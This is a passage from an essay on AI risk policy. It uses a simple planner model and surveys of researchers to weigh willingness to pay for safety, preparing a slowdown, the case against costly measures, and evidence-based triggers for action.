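The published willingness to pay of 87.5% implies that C₀ is about 47,000, which seems very high. With C₀ that high and θ at 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the greatest possible value, so there is almost nothing to gain and the planner tolerates very little risk. If C₀ were 50, the tolerated risk would rise from 0.28% to about 9%, which lies between the two groups' estimates. Willingness to pay would change less, falling from 87.5% to 75%.

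These figures support spending a lot on safety if the spending works, but they don't determine how much to spend. The planner pays 87.5% to remove the risk completely, and nobody knows how much risk any particular research programme or law would remove.

### Agreeing on what to do

People with very different estimates can support the same measure if it costs little enough. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of researchers thought that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment in that survey was 5%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them gave 5% or less and still wanted such research to have higher priority. But "higher priority" doesn't specify a cost, and support might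 shrink if the money had to come from the respondents' own grants.

Another relatively undemanding measure is to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In their letter, they wrote of needing "the option to buy time", according to ACS's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

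Even a sceptic can value that option. Suppose she puts the risk at 1% but thinks there is a 2% chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 30%. She would then want the measure that costs 5 and saves 100, for an expected net gain of 25. A 2% chance of that gain is worth 0.5 units. But she may worry that a government with the tools would use them when the risk was low. If she puts the chance of that above about one in nine, the expected waste outweighs the 0.5 units, and she should oppose the tools.

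More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This matches an online survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews held from 1 to 9 October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter preferred the present pace.

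Just over 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, so support for slowing down seems to extend beyond the most worried. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* also reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity. At least a few respondents must therefore want to slow down a technology they expect to do good. These views are consistent if they think a delay would make a good outcome more likely.

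The survey is too small to establish that most researchers agree. Even with a random sample of 103, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half. Respondents also chose between broad options, without knowing how long a slowdown would last or who would enforce it.

Opinions about how fast to develop AI also reflect beliefs other than the size of the risk. In an earlier survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. Experts can also agree on a problem but not on a remedy. Only 5% of the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed by the US think tank CFR expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, but the experts disagreed on almost everything else.

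Zvi's test for people who disagree about dates is whether a plan works on more than one timeline. He considers a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer. For example, a safety institute that spent its whole endowment next year would fail the second part of the test.

### The case against costly measures

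Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't restrict people on the basis of contested beliefs. There are also practical reasons to hesitate over expensive measures. One is that the case for them applies to other dangers too. Suppose there are twenty independent threats, any one of which would destroy everything, a loss of 100 units. Each has a mean estimated probability of 6% and can be prevented at a cost of 5 units. Each measure looks worthwhile by itself, since it prevents an expected loss of 6 units. But these savings can't be added together, because civilisation can be lost only once. All twenty measures would cost 100 units, the same as the catastrophe, while doing nothing carries a 71% chance of losing 100.

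The argument is strongest against measures that barely pass their threshold, and it assumes that there are many comparable threats. Few other dangers have a mean estimate as high as 18% from researchers in the field that would cause them. Still, a government should compare an expensive AI measure with other uses of the money, not only with doing nothing.

Costly measures can create dangers of their own. Some sceptics say that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms and could produce rules that favour the largest companies, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the biggest danger is that a few organisations capture AI and so control what people read and hear. If he is right, a licensing system that only three companies could afford would make that outcome more likely. Supporters of licensing would have to weigh that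 danger, even if they think he underestimates the risk of an AI takeover.

Opponents can add that laws and agencies are hard to abolish, so an unnecessary measure may cost money for decades. Extinction is far more permanent, so this argument won't sway someone who puts its probability at 30%. But the difficulty of repeal is a reason to prefer measures that expire unless a legislature renews them, since each renewal is a chance to use what people have learned.

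Sceptics and worried experts could compromise by agreeing now on the evidence that would trigger an expensive measure later. Sceptics expect never to pay for it, and worried experts get a promise of action if they turn out to be right. But it is hard to make people keep the promise. The Business Times opinion piece *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when their models would require caution, then moved them as competition increased. A trigger is worth much less to worried experts if the company it restrains can change it, so they have good reason to want a law or an outside body to enforce it.
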